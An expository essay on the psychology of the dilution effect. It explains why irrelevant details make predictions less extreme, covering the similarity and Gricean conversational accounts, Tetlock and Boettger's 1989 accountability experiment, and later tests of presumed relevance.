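# Conversational norms and accountability as explanations of why irrelevant details sway judgments

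## What the dilution effect is and why conversation might explain it

The dilution effect is the finding that people make less extreme predictions from useful evidence when irrelevant details accompany it. In the usual example, people who learn only that a college student studies 31 hours a week predict a high grade average, and people who learn only that he studies 3 hours predict a low one. If the description also mentions how many plants he keeps, both predictions move toward the grades of an ordinary student, sometimes by a lot. Other people who judge the plant detail separately consider it completely irrelevant to grades.

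The psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported the effect in 1981, in *The Dilution Effect*, and Zukier followed with further experiments in 1982. Both papers dealt with predictions about people, whereas a forerunner that Troutman and Shanteau published in 1977 did not. In laboratory tasks with marbles in a bag or balls in an urn, the correct answer can be calculated, and Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, regard dilution in those tasks as a clear-cut error. The correct answer is harder to determine in the case of the student and his plants, which is partly why psychologists disagree about the cause of dilution.

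The evidence for the grade example is now weaker. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, ran the task again in a preregistered study with 796 participants. Some participants saw only diagnostic information that pointed to a high or a low grade average, while others also read irrelevant details, such as that the student described himself as cheerful. The researchers varied the materials so that the result would not depend on one set of details, and they found no evidence of dilution. With a sample that large, the result makes it hard to believe that irrelevant details dilute every prediction they accompany, though it does not cancel findings from other tasks. Any explanation of the effect has to allow for cases where it does not appear.

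### Diagnostic and nondiagnostic information

Diagnostic information bears on the question someone is judging, as hours of study bear on grades. Nondiagnostic information is information that people say has no value for the judgment when they consider it separately. Extremity is the distance of a judgment from the middle or average value of the scale. Suppose the average grade is 3.0 on a scale that ends at 4.0. Predictions of 3.6 and 2.4 then both have an extremity of 0.6. Dilution is the loss of extremity when nondiagnostic information is added. If details about plants and tennis move the predictions to 3.3 and 2.7, their extremity falls by half, to 0.3.

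Probability theory shows why this looks like a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after a new piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose the odds that a student has above-average grades start at 1 to 1, and that studying 31 hours a week is four times as common among students with above-average grades as among the rest. Learning that the student studies 31 hours a week raises the odds to 4 to 1. If keeping plants is equally common in both groups, its likelihood ratio is 1, so learning that the student also keeps plants should multiply the odds by 1 and leave them at 4 to 1.

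All of this depends on participants seeing the detail as irrelevant, so researchers pretest their materials on other people. Tetlock and Boettger, for example, adapted a procedure from Nisbett and his co-authors. Forty-five undergraduates marked each of 50 items about a student with a plus if it suggested a very high grade average, a minus if it suggested a very low one, and a zero if, taken by itself, it was of no value. An item counted as nondiagnostic only if at least 80% of the raters gave it a zero. The items that met this standard included statements that the student plays tennis or racquetball three or four times a month and that he has never dated one person for longer than two months.

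Two further checks tested whether the items might matter in less obvious ways. Details that mean nothing singly could be informative together, so 15 more students read the chosen items as a set and judged whether such a person would have grades above or below the university's average. They still found the items uninformative. An item might also be a sign of *average* grades. Someone who plays a bit of tennis and calls himself cheerful sounds like a typical student, and if typical students get typical grades, it would be sensible to move the prediction toward the middle. Another 40 people could therefore rate items as indicative of the average. More than 80% of them still rated each chosen item as nondiagnostic. They were willing to use the "average" option, since more than half of them chose it for 15 of the 50 items.

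These checks are careful, but nobody rated the details alongside the hours of study. People might think that playing a little tennis is uninformative about students in general but informative about a student who studies 31 hours a week and has little time to spare. The pretests also measure opinion, so they establish that people see no link between plants and grades, which is what the argument requires, but not whether a link exists.

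### The similarity account

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley explained dilution using the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how much it resembles a typical case. Kahneman and Tversky had demonstrated this habit in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) with a personality sketch of a graduate student, Tom W. One group ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to the typical graduate student in each. A second group, 114 graduate students in psychology, read the same sketch and ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in each. The two rankings matched almost exactly, although the fields differed greatly in size and a sensible forecaster would have favored the larger ones.

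To get from resemblance to dilution one needs a rule for how resemblance works, and Tversky supplied one in 1977. Similarity rises with the features two things share and falls with the features that only one of them has. In symbols, for a person with the set of features A and a typical case with the set of features B:

similarity = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A but not B) − β·f(B but not A)

Here f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are weights. The student who studies 3 hours a week closely matches most people's picture of a student with poor grades, because idleness is central to that picture and makes the shared term large. If people also learn that he plays tennis and keeps plants, which are not part of the picture, the shared term stays the same, the second term grows, and similarity drops. People who predict by similarity will then be less sure that his grades are poor.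 They will also be less sure that the student who studies 31 hours has good grades, because tennis and plants are not part of the picture of a star student either.

On this account, the details weaken the prediction simply by being present, no matter who mentioned the plants or why. The account also implies that a detail can be worthless as a predictor and still fit the typical case well, which the pretests do not guard against. Peters and Rothbart (2000) followed up this possibility with two experiments in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*. They concluded that nondiagnostic details can weaken a prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how typical the details are of the category. In their view, the 1981 experiments produced dilution because the details used happened to fit the category badly. If they are right, a replication with a different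 mix of details could well find no dilution, though nobody has shown that this explains the result Highhouse and colleagues got.

### Grice's maxims

The rival explanation starts from the philosophy of language. H. Paul Grice set out to explain how people manage to convey more than their words literally mean. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observed that conversations are normally cooperative efforts with some shared purpose or direction, and proposed that each participant expects the others to contribute what that purpose calls for at that point. He named this the cooperative principle, and sorted the more specific expectations beneath it into four groups of maxims:

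- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true, which rules out both what you believe to be false and what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding obscurity and ambiguity.

The maxims describe what listeners assume as much as what speakers should do, and listeners keep assuming them even when a remark seems to break one. In Grice's example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. The speaker replies that the friend is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener didn't ask about prison, but assumes that the speaker is still cooperating and looks for a thought that would make the remark relevant. The listener infers that the speaker thinks the friend is the sort of person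 who might steal. Grice called a meaning inferred in this way a conversational implicature.

The presumption of relevance is the assumption that what a speaker says bears on the purpose of the exchange. Grice was unsure whether a maxim against giving too much information belonged on his list, since the excess might merely waste time. But he came close to describing the trouble this presumption can cause when he noted that excess information may mislead hearers, because they think there must be some particular point to it.

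### The conversational account of dilution

A participant in a dilution experiment is in effect the listener in a conversation. The experimenter asks for a prediction of a student's grades and provides a description that mentions the student keeps plants. The participant knows that the experimenter chose what to include, infers that the plants are there for a reason, and looks for a way to use them. Perhaps someone who keeps plants alive is conscientious, or perhaps he wastes his afternoons. Whatever the participant concludes then affects the prediction. Igou and Bless (2005) state the central idea in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, which is that the rules of everyday communication usually lead people to treat the information they receive as relevant.

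Counting an extra item may make predictions milder because people average their evidence instead of adding it up. Disagreement about what the item means might not have this effect. If some participants read the plants as a good sign and others as a bad one, their predictions might scatter in both directions and leave the average where it was. With averaging, even a favorable reading can lower a prediction. Suppose a participant thinks 31 hours of study suggests a grade of 3.6 and that the plants, as a sign of conscientiousness, suggest 3.2. If the plants get a quarter of the weight, the prediction is 0.75 × 3.6 + 0.25 × 3.2 = 3.5, which is lower than the 3.6 suggested by study time alone.

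Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) describe another explanation in *The dilution effect*. Participants may suspect that an item is diagnostic in some way they cannot work out. This makes the evidence as a whole noisier for them, so they should revise their beliefs more cautiously. An advantage of this explanation is that participants need not invent a story about plants. It also fits the experiment better than Grice's bank example does, since the remark about prison has a fairly obvious point, unlike the remark about plants.

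The conversational account changes how the pretest results should be interpreted. A pretest rater who gives the plants a zero is answering a direct question about whether they are useful, and "of no value" is one of the available answers. A participant in the main experiment reads about the same plants in a description written for predicting grades. The plants themselves may be worthless as evidence, but the experimenter's mention of them could still be informative. In terms of Bayes' rule, the pretest shows a likelihood ratio of 1 for keeping plants, but it doesn't establish the ratio for *being told* about plants by someone who presumably knows what matters.

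Whether dilution is an error therefore depends partly on its cause. Tetlock and Boettger point out that people rarely say things wholly irrelevant to the purpose of a conversation, so a good Bayesian would begin an experiment thinking that whatever the experimenter provides is very likely relevant. If participants reason this way, their guess is reasonable, and the experimenter misled them by breaking the maxim of relation. Under the similarity account, participants have no such defense, because they would be letting plants affect a prediction that plants have nothing to do with.

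A good way to separate the conversational account from the similarity account is to keep the irrelevant details fixed and change what their presence implies. Grice noted that a speaker can cancel an implicature, for instance by making it clear that they are not cooperating in the usual way. If participants have good reason to think that nobody selected the details for their relevance, the conversational account predicts less dilution. The similarity account predicts the same amount, since the student still keeps his plants. Tetlock and Boettger suggest that dilution should vanish when the extra material is too remote for anyone to weave in, such as methane storms on Jupiter. They may well be right, but this is a weaker test because the similarity account leads to the same prediction. A storm on Jupiter is not a feature of the student, so it cannot make him look less like a failing one.

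### Why accountability ought to help

Accountability is the expectation that one will have to explain or justify a judgment to someone else. By the late 1980s, Tetlock had gathered a good deal of evidence that it reduces sloppy thinking. He argued that people who expect questions first raise objections to their own views, and so examine the evidence more carefully, especially the parts that do not fit. He thought this happens only if people do not know the audience's opinion, which they could otherwise just adopt, and if they learn that they are accountable before they see the evidence and form a view.

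Tetlock measured the change in thinking with a score for integrative complexity. Participants write down their thoughts, and trained coders rate the text from 1 to 7 according to how many considerations the writer distinguishes and how far the writer connects them. "This person does nothing but study" scores low. Saying that the person works hard, but only when a subject interests him, scores higher because it includes two considerations. The top scores go to people who also explain how the considerations relate to one another.

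Tetlock and Boettger summarize earlier experiments on accountability. In a 1983 study of legal decisions, accountable participants remembered the evidence better and showed no primacy effect, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. A 1985 study examined over-attribution, the tendency to explain behavior by a person's character and neglect situational pressures. Participants inferred a writer's attitudes from an essay, and those who expected to justify their impressions made more allowance for the circumstances in which it was written. In 1987, Tetlock and Kim asked people to predict how others had answered a personality test. Accountability made the predictions more accurate and brought participants' confidence closer to their real accuracy, and these improvements were associated with more complex thinking.

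In each of these tasks, people typically settled too early on too little of the evidence, so considering more of it was likely to help. The same remedy suits dilution less well, because a participant who already knows the hours of study gains nothing by considering the plants too. If people dilute because they try to use everything they hear, those who expect to explain themselves may try harder and dilute more. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that such people did dilute more.

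## The 1989 experiment in which accountability increased dilution

Tetlock and Boettger had predicted this increase because they thought accountable people take in more considerations and try to connect them. But people who expect questions might also avoid strong statements and answer near the middle of the scale, whatever they privately believe. Tetlock and Boettger included several conditions to find out whether accountability changed how people thought or only made their answers more cautious.

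### What the participants read and expected

The participants were 160 undergraduates, who took part for course credit or four dollars. Each made two predictions. One was the grade average of a student called Robert, and the other was the likelihood that David, a psychotherapy patient, was a child abuser. For each prediction the researchers assigned people at random to 16 cells, with 10 people in each. The cells combined two directions of evidence (pointing to a high answer or a low one), two levels of accountability and four sets of information:

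- Diagnostic only: Robert studied 31 hours a week, or 3. David either had a serious drinking problem and violent sadomasochistic fantasies that aroused him, or wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a neighborhood school to promote good race relations.
- Diluted: participants read the same evidence plus details that pretest raters had judged worthless. Robert's friends considered him honest, for instance, and he played tennis or racquetball. David had an IQ of 110, had injured his back skiing and liked to tell jokes.
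- Contradictory: participants also read evidence for the opposite conclusion. The Robert who studied 31 hours found most of his courses boring, while the Robert who studied 3 hours found most of his extremely interesting. The David who volunteered at the school had no friends, and his stepfather had sexually assaulted him.
- Augmented: participants read further evidence for the same conclusion. The hard-working Robert enjoyed intellectual activities, and the idle one did not want a high-powered career if it meant giving up a relaxed life. The David with the drinking problem was now the one with no friends and an abusive stepfather.

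The augmented descriptions help test whether length matters. If people made milder predictions simply because they had more to read, they would also do so when the extra material was supporting evidence.

Before anyone saw the evidence, the researchers made half the participants accountable by telling them they would be interviewed afterwards about the types of information people use to form impressions of others. These participants signed a form allowing the researchers to tape the interview. The other half were told that their answers were confidential and that nobody, including the experimenter, would know how they had responded.

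Participants then read a description, spent five minutes thinking about it and writing down their thoughts, made their prediction and rated their confidence in it. The experimenter had told them that they might or might not find the information useful. If they found none of it useful, they were to answer with the average, which was about 3.0 for grades at Berkeley. The equivalent answer for David was 6, the midpoint of an 11-point scale, meaning that he was no more or less likely than anyone else to be an abuser.

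### How far the predictions moved

Study time mattered a great deal. Across all conditions, participants predicted an average of 3.42 for the hard-working Robert and 2.59 for the idle one. These figures lie almost equally far from 3.0, and the irrelevant details had much the same effect in both directions. Tetlock and Boettger therefore combined the two directions and analyzed the extremity of the predictions. They did the same for David. Combining the directions left 20 people in each of the groups in this table, which gives their mean extremity:

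| Information | Grades, unaccountable | Grades, accountable | Patient, unaccountable | Patient, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Diluted | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Contradictory | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Augmented | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant details diluted the predictions of unaccountable participants in both tasks. The extremity of their predictions fell from 0.575 to 0.315 for grades, a loss of about 45%, and from 2.35 to 1.45 for the patient, a loss of about 38%. Among accountable participants, the loss was about 82% in both tasks, from 0.62 to 0.11 for grades and from 2.55 to 0.45 for the patient.

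In grade points, an extremity of 0.62 corresponds to predicting about 3.62 for the student who studies 31 hours a week and 2.38 for the one who studies 3. An extremity of 0.11 corresponds to 3.11 and 2.89. After accountable participants read about Robert's tennis, honesty, cheerfulness and love life, a tenfold difference in study time changed their predictions by only about a fifth of a grade point.

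The contradictory evidence is a useful comparison because it gave people a good reason to move their judgments toward the average. In the grade task, it made unaccountable participants' judgments about 70% less extreme, while irrelevant details made them 45% less extreme. For accountable participants, the reductions were 88% and 82%. The patient task produced a similar pattern, with reductions of 94% and 38% for unaccountable participants and 90% and 82% for accountable ones. People who expected an interview thus reacted to David's jokes and skiing injury nearly as strongly as they reacted to real counterevidence.

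Tetlock and Boettger had considered the opposite possibility, that accountability would make people more discriminating. Accountable participants would then have moderated their predictions more when the evidence conflicted and less when the additions were worthless, widening the gap between the diluted and contradictory conditions. Instead, the gap shrank from 0.14 to 0.035 for grades and from 1.30 to 0.20 for the patient. For the patient, some of this shrinkage was hard to avoid because contradictory evidence had already brought the unaccountable group's predictions almost to the average, leaving no room for a further drop. But accountable participants did moderate their predictions more, rather than less, in the diluted conditions.

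### Why simple caution does not fit

With diagnostic evidence alone, accountable participants made marginally more extreme predictions than unaccountable ones in both tasks (0.62 against 0.575 for grades, and 2.55 against 2.35 for the patient). If accountability just made people reluctant to commit themselves, it should have pulled every prediction toward the middle, including these.

The augmented conditions are even stronger evidence against the caution explanation. Given extra supporting evidence, accountable participants made more extreme predictions than unaccountable ones, at 0.78 against 0.67 for grades and 3.65 against 2.65 for the patient. The patient difference was statistically significant by itself. For grades, Tetlock and Boettger tested the augmented and contradictory conditions together and found that accountable participants responded significantly more to the additional evidence,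 whether it supported or contradicted the original evidence. Participants who expected a taped interview were readier to estimate that a man was very likely to be a child abuser, which is striking because that estimate is uncomfortable to defend.

Accountable participants rated their confidence slightly lower than unaccountable participants did in both tasks, averaging 4.39 against 4.71 for grades and 4.42 against 4.71 for the patient. This difference did not vary significantly with the kind of information they had read. Accountable participants were apparently somewhat more hesitant in general, but this did not affect their predictions when the evidence all pointed one way.

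A narrower form of caution could still produce all of these results. People might be willing to defend a strong prediction when everything in the description supports it, but back off when the description contains something an interviewer could ask about. They might then hedge because of the unused detail about Robert's dating, even if they privately thought it worthless. One way to test this would be to announce the interview only after people have read the description and formed an impression, which the 1989 experiment did not do. It would then be too late for them to read more carefully, but they would still have the same reason to avoid awkward questions.

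### More complex thoughts and stranger inferences

Participants' written thoughts are the main evidence that accountability changed how they thought. Two coders scored these thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale of 1 to 7. Their scores agreed closely (a correlation of 0.89), although only one coder was unaware of the design and hypotheses. Among participants who read the diluted descriptions, those who were accountable averaged 2.10 in both tasks, while those who were not averaged 1.50 for Robert and 1.60 for David. With diagnostic evidence alone, accountability made no difference to complexity for Robert (1.35 against 1.40), presumably because participants had only one fact, about his study time, to consider.

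These scores are low. A text scores 2 if it hints at more than one consideration, such as through a qualifier or an admission of uncertainty, and 3 if it clearly distinguishes several. The typical accountable participant moved from an impression built on one consideration to something closer to "hard-working, perhaps, but" than to an elaborate theory of Robert's character.

In the diluted conditions, participants with more complex thoughts made less extreme predictions, with a correlation of −0.46 between complexity and extremity in each task. In the augmented conditions, the correlations were positive, at 0.25 and 0.23. Neither was significant by itself, but both differed clearly from the negative correlations. People who thought more about the material seem to have been more influenced by whatever it contained, and irrelevant details moved their predictions toward the middle.

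Tetlock and Boettger then examined whether complexity could be the link between accountability and dilution. They used a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly accountability and extremity would go together among people with the same complexity score:

partial r = (r(A,E) − r(A,C) × r(C,E)) / √[(1 − r(A,C)²)(1 − r(C,E)²)]

A is accountability, E is extremity and C is complexity. If accountability dilutes predictions entirely by making thought more complex, the partial correlation between accountability and extremity, controlling for complexity, should be close to zero. In the diluted grade condition, extremity correlated at −0.36 with accountability and at −0.46 with complexity. The published test for complexity implies a correlation of about 0.39 between accountability and complexity. The formula then gives a partial correlation of about −0.22, close to the −0.21 that Tetlock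 and Boettger reported. For the patient, controlling for complexity changed the correlation from −0.35 to −0.23.

Complexity therefore accounts for some of the effect but leaves much of it unexplained. In a further analysis that adjusted for complexity, the extra dilution among accountable participants remained significant for grades and fell just short of significance for the patient (p = 0.08). Tetlock and Boettger call this at most moderate support for their explanation. The evidence is also correlational, because nobody assigned participants to think in more or less complex ways. Someone who already found Robert hard to read might both write a more qualified sketch and make a milder prediction. Accountable participants also expected an interview when they wrote their thoughts, so they may have added some qualifications for the interviewer's benefit.

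Among unaccountable participants, the complexity of their thinking was not significantly related to how extreme their judgments were, and adjusting for complexity did not change the results. Irrelevant details still made these participants' judgments around 40% less extreme. Complex thinking therefore does not appear to be necessary for ordinary dilution, and accountability may have added a different effect.

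Judging by their reported thoughts, accountable participants in the diluted conditions worked hard to find meaning in the irrelevant details. One took the fact that Robert had never dated anyone for longer than two months as a sign of emotional instability, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality. Both thought these traits would harm his grades. A third inferred from his occasional tennis that he had plenty of energy, and counted that in his favor. Tetlock and Boettger call this "interpretive overkill" and report that it was more common in the more complex sketches, though they give no count.

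A chapter Tetlock wrote with Barbara Mellers for the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) lists the 1989 experiment among the perverse effects of accountability and describes the result as a greater tendency to be distracted by cues of little diagnostic value. "Distracted" is not quite the right word, because the participant who took cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality was paying close attention and had built an argument.

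Both explanations of dilution can accommodate such arguments. Tetlock and Boettger favored the similarity explanation in their main interpretation. On this view, the harder people tried to fit irrelevant facts into their picture of Robert, the less he resembled a typical star student or a typical failing one. In terms of Tversky's formula, accountability would increase the weight of the features Robert does not share with the typical case. On the conversational account, the same participants were looking for the point of a remark they assumed was relevant.

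### How much the experiment can establish

The percentages look more precise than they are. With 20 people in each group, the extra dilution among accountable participants was significant in both tasks, but not by a wide margin (p of about 0.02 for grades and 0.04 for the patient). Based on calculations from the published tests, the extra dilution was 0.25 grade points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.47. For the patient it was 1.2 scale points, with an interval from about 0.1 to 2.3. Accountability may have doubled the dilution, as the averages suggest, or barely increased it.

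The two tasks agreed, but the same 160 students did both, so this is less reassuring than agreement between two separate experiments would be. Dilution among unaccountable participants in the grade task was about 1.1 standard deviations, which is extremely large for experimental psychology. Highhouse and colleagues, with about five times as many participants, found none. Small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate effects, and this one may well have done so. Accountability also does not always increase dilution. According to *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006), it made no difference to the amount of dilution in earlier experiments with auditors.

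The two groups differed in more than whether they expected to explain themselves. The accountable participants had also lost their anonymity, agreed to a recording and heard what the interview would be about. The comparison group had more privacy than people in most experiments, since not even the experimenter would know their answers. No group fell in between, such as people who gave their names but expected no interview. Many years later, Tetlock told the journalist Beck (2017) that accountability was not a single variable and that it depends on "who must answer to whom for what under what ground rules." By that definition, the 1989 experiment tested one particular arrangement.

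The topic of the interview may have been the most important part of that arrangement. Participants heard that the researchers wanted to explore the types of information people use. Someone about to discuss how they used a set of information could reasonably conclude that they were supposed to use it, and admitting that they had ignored four of the five details might sound like a poor answer. If so, the announcement increased dilution by strengthening the presumption of relevance, and the need to justify a judgment might not have had the same effect without it.

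Tetlock's own theory makes this a serious worry. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) treats conforming to an audience's known views as the low-effort course, which people take if they have not already committed themselves. Participants in the dilution experiment did not know what the interviewer thought of Robert's grades, but they had a fairly good idea of what interested the interviewer. They may have conformed to the interviewer's apparent wishes by having something to say about each item.

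However, the experimenter had explicitly told all participants that they might not find the information useful, and had given them an acceptable answer if they did not. This is close to what Grice meant by canceling an implicature. If dilution came entirely from a belief that the experimenter vouched for every detail, the warning should have weakened that belief and reduced dilution considerably. Yet irrelevant details still made unaccountable participants' judgments 38% to 45% less extreme, and reduced the extremity of accountable participants' judgments far more.

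The warning was not very specific, however. "Might or might not" allows that all the information is useful, and the option of answering 3.0, the average, was for people who thought none of it was. Someone who trusted the study hours but doubted the tennis should have predicted as if the tennis had not come up, but nobody had told participants that some items might be useless while others were good. Mentioning the average may even have made it a more attractive compromise for anyone who was unsure. The warning counts against a purely conversational explanation, but a participant could have heard it and still assumed that each detail was there for a reason.

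### Dilution as a reply to a conversational partner

Tetlock and Boettger treat dilution as an error for most of their paper, but end by considering whether it is a sensible response to the person who provided the description. The accountability result fits this view fairly well. Unaccountable participants are in a one-sided conversation that ends with their prediction, while accountable participants expect questions afterward and may think the experimenter expects them to use all of the evidence "in preparation for the conversation." Tetlock and Boettger offer this as an alternative to their own explanation. The greater dilution could come as much from participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants as from a flaw in how they judge similarity.

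Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, extended the argument to a family of supposed errors. In everyday conversation, a listener puzzled by a remark about someone's dating history can ask what it has to do with his grades. Participants in an experiment usually can't ask, because the researcher has to treat everyone alike, so they rely on the presumption of relevance even more than usual. Schwarz thought this reliance probably contributed "to some extent" to dilution, and cited the 1989 experiment.

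His best evidence comes from other tasks. In one experiment, he and his colleagues gave participants a personality sketch of a man from a group that was 30% engineers and asked how likely the man was to be an engineer. When a psychologist had supposedly written the sketch, participants put the probability at 76%, well above the group's 30%. When a computer had supposedly assembled the same sentences at random, the estimate fell to 40%. Participants no longer had reason to think that somebody had chosen the sentences for the task.

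Schwarz also describes an experiment by Wright and Wells on over-attribution, which Tetlock had studied in 1985. Participants read an essay whose writer had no choice about which side to argue, and tended to infer that he believed what he wrote. They did so less when the researchers said that they had selected the materials at random and that some might not be pertinent. If accountable people rely more on whatever the experimenter provides, they should rely more on the essay, yet Tetlock had found that accountability reduced over-attribution. This is probably because the experimenter also told participants that the writer had no choice, and accountable participants relied more on that information too.

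Schwarz (2004), in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation*, concluded in general that experiments exaggerate how common such errors are outside the laboratory. The 1989 results don't show whether this is true of dilution, because the researchers never varied whether participants had reason to assume the information was relevant. Tetlock and Boettger expected that researchers could settle the psychological question by presenting the information in more and less conversational ways, and Tetlock and colleagues varied the presentation this way in 1996. Tetlock and Boettger were less hopeful about agreement on whether dilution is an error, since thinking that looks badly flawed by one standard can look quite reasonable by another.

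### Facts too absurd to use

Tetlock and Boettger predicted that details as remote as storms on Jupiter or recent communal violence in Burundi would not dilute judgments, but they did not test this. They thought a person would need to be "imaginative to the point of delusion" to connect either with a student's grades.

Such a test would be hard to interpret. The researchers noted that an experimenter who brings up Burundi while asking about Robert's grades would seem unreliable, or even unwell. Participants would then have two reasons to disregard the remark: they cannot use it, and they no longer trust the speaker. If no dilution occurred, it would be unclear which reason mattered.

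Milder cases are more informative. Fein and Hilton (1992), in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members*, summarize three studies they had published in 1989 on how stereotypes affect judgments of individuals. They distinguished details that are useless for almost any judgment from "pseudorelevant" ones, which are useless for the question at hand but useful for many other judgments about people. For judging how health-conscious someone is, the person's relationship with their parents is pseudorelevant, while buying a notebook before class is clearly irrelevant. Pseudorelevant details consistently diluted the effect of stereotypes, but clearly irrelevant ones diluted it very little. This supports the idea of a limit and suggests that dilution can fade long before a detail becomes absurd.

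In their 1992 experiment, Fein and Hilton asked 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans how likely they were to vote for a candidate whose party they knew. Some participants read clearly irrelevant material, for example that he had a brother named Jeff and a dog named Boomer. Others read pseudorelevant material, for example that one of his best friends from high school had died in a car accident. At least 85% of pretest raters had judged each description unhelpful for deciding how to vote. Participants' voting intentions shifted by an average of 15 percentage points after pseudorelevant material and 9 points after clearly irrelevant material, compared with their answers about a candidate known only by party. Those who read pseudorelevant material also rated the candidate as less like a typical member of his party, as the similarity account predicts.

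The cover story makes this result harder to explain by conversational norms. Fein and Hilton told participants that observers had followed the candidates and written down everything, including trivia, and that the passages they would read had been picked at random. This was meant to make participants feel free to ignore any of it. They thus had little reason to think that anyone had chosen the detail about the dead friend for its bearing on the vote, yet it still weakened the influence of party. But every participant heard the same story, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would have been larger without it.

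Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, found evidence against an early limit. Obviously irrelevant information about a product weakened people's belief that it would deliver a benefit they wanted, even after they had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant. This happened only when people processed the information with the benefit in mind. Meyvis and Janiszewski concluded that people look for signs that the product will deliver the benefit, and count anything else as a failure to confirm. On that explanation, people don't need to fit a detail into a story for it to weaken their belief, so even a detail too remote to interpret, such as a storm on Jupiter, might dilute a prediction if people came across it while checking for support.

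## The 1996 test of accountability and presumed relevance together

One way to test the presumption of relevance is to keep the information the same and change who seems to have chosen it. The clearest precedent is the experiment with the psychologist's and the computer's sketches in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* (Schwarz, Strack and colleagues, 1987; published in *Social Cognition* in 1991). It used a task that Kahneman and Tversky had made famous in 1973.

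### The psychologist and the computer

Kahneman and Tversky's participants read personality sketches of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some learned that the group contained 30 engineers, and others that it contained 70. One sketch described a man who had no interest in politics and spent most of his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants estimated the probability that he was an engineer. The proportion of engineers in the group, or base rate, should have mattered a great deal, but people thought he was most likely an engineer in either case.

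Schwarz and colleagues found several hints in the original instructions that participants should use the sketch. The instructions said that a panel of psychologists had interviewed and tested the engineers and lawyers, and most people think of psychologists as experts on personality, not on proportions. They also said that a panel of experts had done the same task very accurately, and that participants would earn a bonus for estimates close to the experts'. Participants who assumed that these experts were also psychologists could conclude that they would earn the bonus by reading the sketch as a psychologist would. Each participant also judged five people, with a new sketch each time but the same base rate, so someone who relied only on the base rate would have given the same answer five times.

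To find out whether such hints mattered, Schwarz and colleagues recruited 44 German students who were visiting an open house at the University of Heidelberg's psychology department. All of them learned that the group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The experiment varied two things, which left about 11 people in each of its four groups:

- The source of the sketch: some students read that a psychologist or researcher had written it. Others read that a computer had put together the same description by drawing sentences at random from the psychologists' or researchers' files.
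- The kind of task: in the psychology version, psychologists had collected the information and psychologists were the experts who could solve the problem. In the statistics version, the information came from unspecified "researchers" and the experts were statisticians.

The computer drew its sentences at random from the same files, so students had no more reason to doubt that each one was true. The only difference was that they could no longer assume someone had picked the sentences because they contained useful information about the man.

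The researchers predicted that students would rely less on the computer's selection in the psychology version, but they were less sure about the statistics version. Students might ignore the sketch whoever wrote it, because statisticians work with proportions. But statisticians also value random samples, so students might trust a random draw more than a summary by a researcher who might know nothing about personality.

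Schwarz later singled out the estimates of 76% for the psychologist's sketch and 40% for the computer's. By Bayes' rule, moving from a base rate of 30% to 76% requires a likelihood ratio of about 7.4, while moving to 40% requires about 1.6. The students treated the same sentences as strong evidence when they were attributed to a psychologist and as almost worthless when they were attributed to a computer.

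These figures are rough because each group had so few students, but a second experiment found a similar pattern. People relied more on the sketch when the instructions implied that psychologists, rather than statisticians, knew the right answers. They also relied on it more when they judged several sketches against one base rate than when the base rate varied.

The random draw may have changed more than the presumption of relevance. A psychologist summarizing a person would presumably mention anything important that pointed the other way, such as a law degree, but a computer picking sentences at random could easily leave it out. Students may therefore have discounted the computer's sketch partly because they worried about what was missing. That is still an inference about the communicator, but it involves Grice's maxim of quantity more than his maxim of relation.

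This task also differs from dilution in the direction of the effect. When the students trusted that somebody had chosen the sentences for a reason, their estimates moved 46 percentage points away from the base rate, compared with 10 points when they did not. The presumption of relevance made their answers more extreme, although in a dilution experiment it is supposed to make them less extreme.

### Adding accountability

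Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger (1996), in *The dilution effect: Judgmental bias, conversational convention, or a bit of both?*, applied this strategy to dilution. They gave both accountable and unaccountable people three kinds of instructions, making six combinations. The instructions affirmed the assumption that the information was relevant, suspended it, or left the matter open.

Varying accountability and presumed relevance together helps separate two explanations for a 1989 result, in which people who expected an interview diluted their predictions about twice as much as people who did not. They may have thought harder about every item, or they may have cared more about what the experimenter wanted from them. Making it clear that the items may be irrelevant largely removes the second reason but leaves the first.

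The three possibilities in the title lead to different predictions for people who no longer have reason to presume relevance:

| Cause of dilution | Unaccountable people | Accountable people |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational convention only | No dilution | No dilution |
| Judgmental bias only | Dilution | As much dilution or more |
| Both, with accountable people following the instructions more closely | Some dilution | Little or no dilution |

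A possible explanation for the last row is that people who expect no questions skim the instructions and then judge the student by whatever impression the description leaves. People who expect an interview have more reason to remember that the details might be worthless and ignore them. Accountability would then increase dilution when people think they should use everything and reduce it when they know they need not. This would fit Tetlock's earlier research, in which accountable people usually made better use of what the experimenter had told them.

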